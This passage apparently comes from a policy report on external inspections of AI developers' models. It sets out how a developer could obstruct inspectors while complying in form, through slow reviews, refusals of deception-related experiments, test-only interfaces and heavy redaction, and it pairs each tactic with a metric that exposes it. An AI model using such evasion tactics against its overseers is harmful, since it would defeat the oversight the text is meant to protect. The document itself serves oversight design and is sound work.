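Paragraph 5 draws on the ban on information blocking. It puts the burden of proof on the host because an inspector can rarely prove why her request took three weeks. The sanctions in paragraph 6 are effective only if customers or regulators care about the certificate, so they depend on the levers described above.

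### Complying on paper

A developer that wants the certificate but not the findings could obstruct an inspection without refusing any request. It could build the interface, pass the public suite and admit every inspector the panel approves, but send each experiment to a reviewer who takes a full working day. An inspector searching for a hidden objective needs the result of one experiment to design the next. If she needs 40 in a row and each takes 10 minutes, she waits less than seven hours. If each takes a working day, she waits 40 working days, twice the minimum length of an inspection.

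Median waiting times can conceal this. If 95 per cent of experiments finish in minutes and the other 5 per cent take three days, the median wait is only minutes. But a sequence of 40 experiments has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one slow one, and on average it includes two, which add six days. The host should therefore report waiting times for its slowest 5 per cent of experiments as well as the median.

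Refusals can also depend on the research topic. An assessor can test for this by submitting the same 60 intervention graphs twice, once with neutral prompts and once with prompts about deception. If the host refuses 6 of the neutral requests and 18 of the others, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The graphs are identical, so the developer can't attribute the gap to their size or operations.

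| How a developer could obstruct | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Slow reviews and queues | Median and slowest 5 per cent of waiting times, compared with those of the developer's own staff for the same experiment |
| Refusals on sensitive subjects | Refusal rates for identical graphs with different prompts |
| A good interface only for tests | Results from the assessor's hidden logins, compared with the published ones |
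| Frequent changes to component names | Share of last quarter's experiments that still run |
| A narrow scope for each inspection | Questions in the application compared with those the report could answer |
| Maintenance during working hours | Availability in the hours when inspectors are logged in |
| Heavy redaction | Number of redactions, and how many the referee overturned |

Comparing inspectors' wait times with those of the developer's own staff is probably the most useful measurement, because it allows for real technical limits. A trillion-parameter model may be slow for everybody, but if employees wait 5 minutes and inspectors wait 5 hours for the same calculation, the model isn't causing the difference. Developers will object that employees have passed stricter security checks. That is a fair reason to delay an inspector's first login, but not the thousandth request from an inspector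 the host has already vetted.

Publishing a measurement also gives hosts a reason to game it. A host could answer simple requests quickly to improve its median, or approve a request and return a result too coarsely rounded to use. Brundage and colleagues add that a narrow scope lets a company keep a commitment in form but not in substance, and they want every audit report to list what the auditor left out, including anything the company denied her. The coordinator should also ask each inspector, after she leaves, whether she could answer the question in her application and, if not, what stopped her. Her answers are subjective, and a disappointed researcher may blame the host for her own bad idea. But if inspectors finish nine projects in ten at one developer and three in ten at another, customers should know this before they treat the two certificates as equal.
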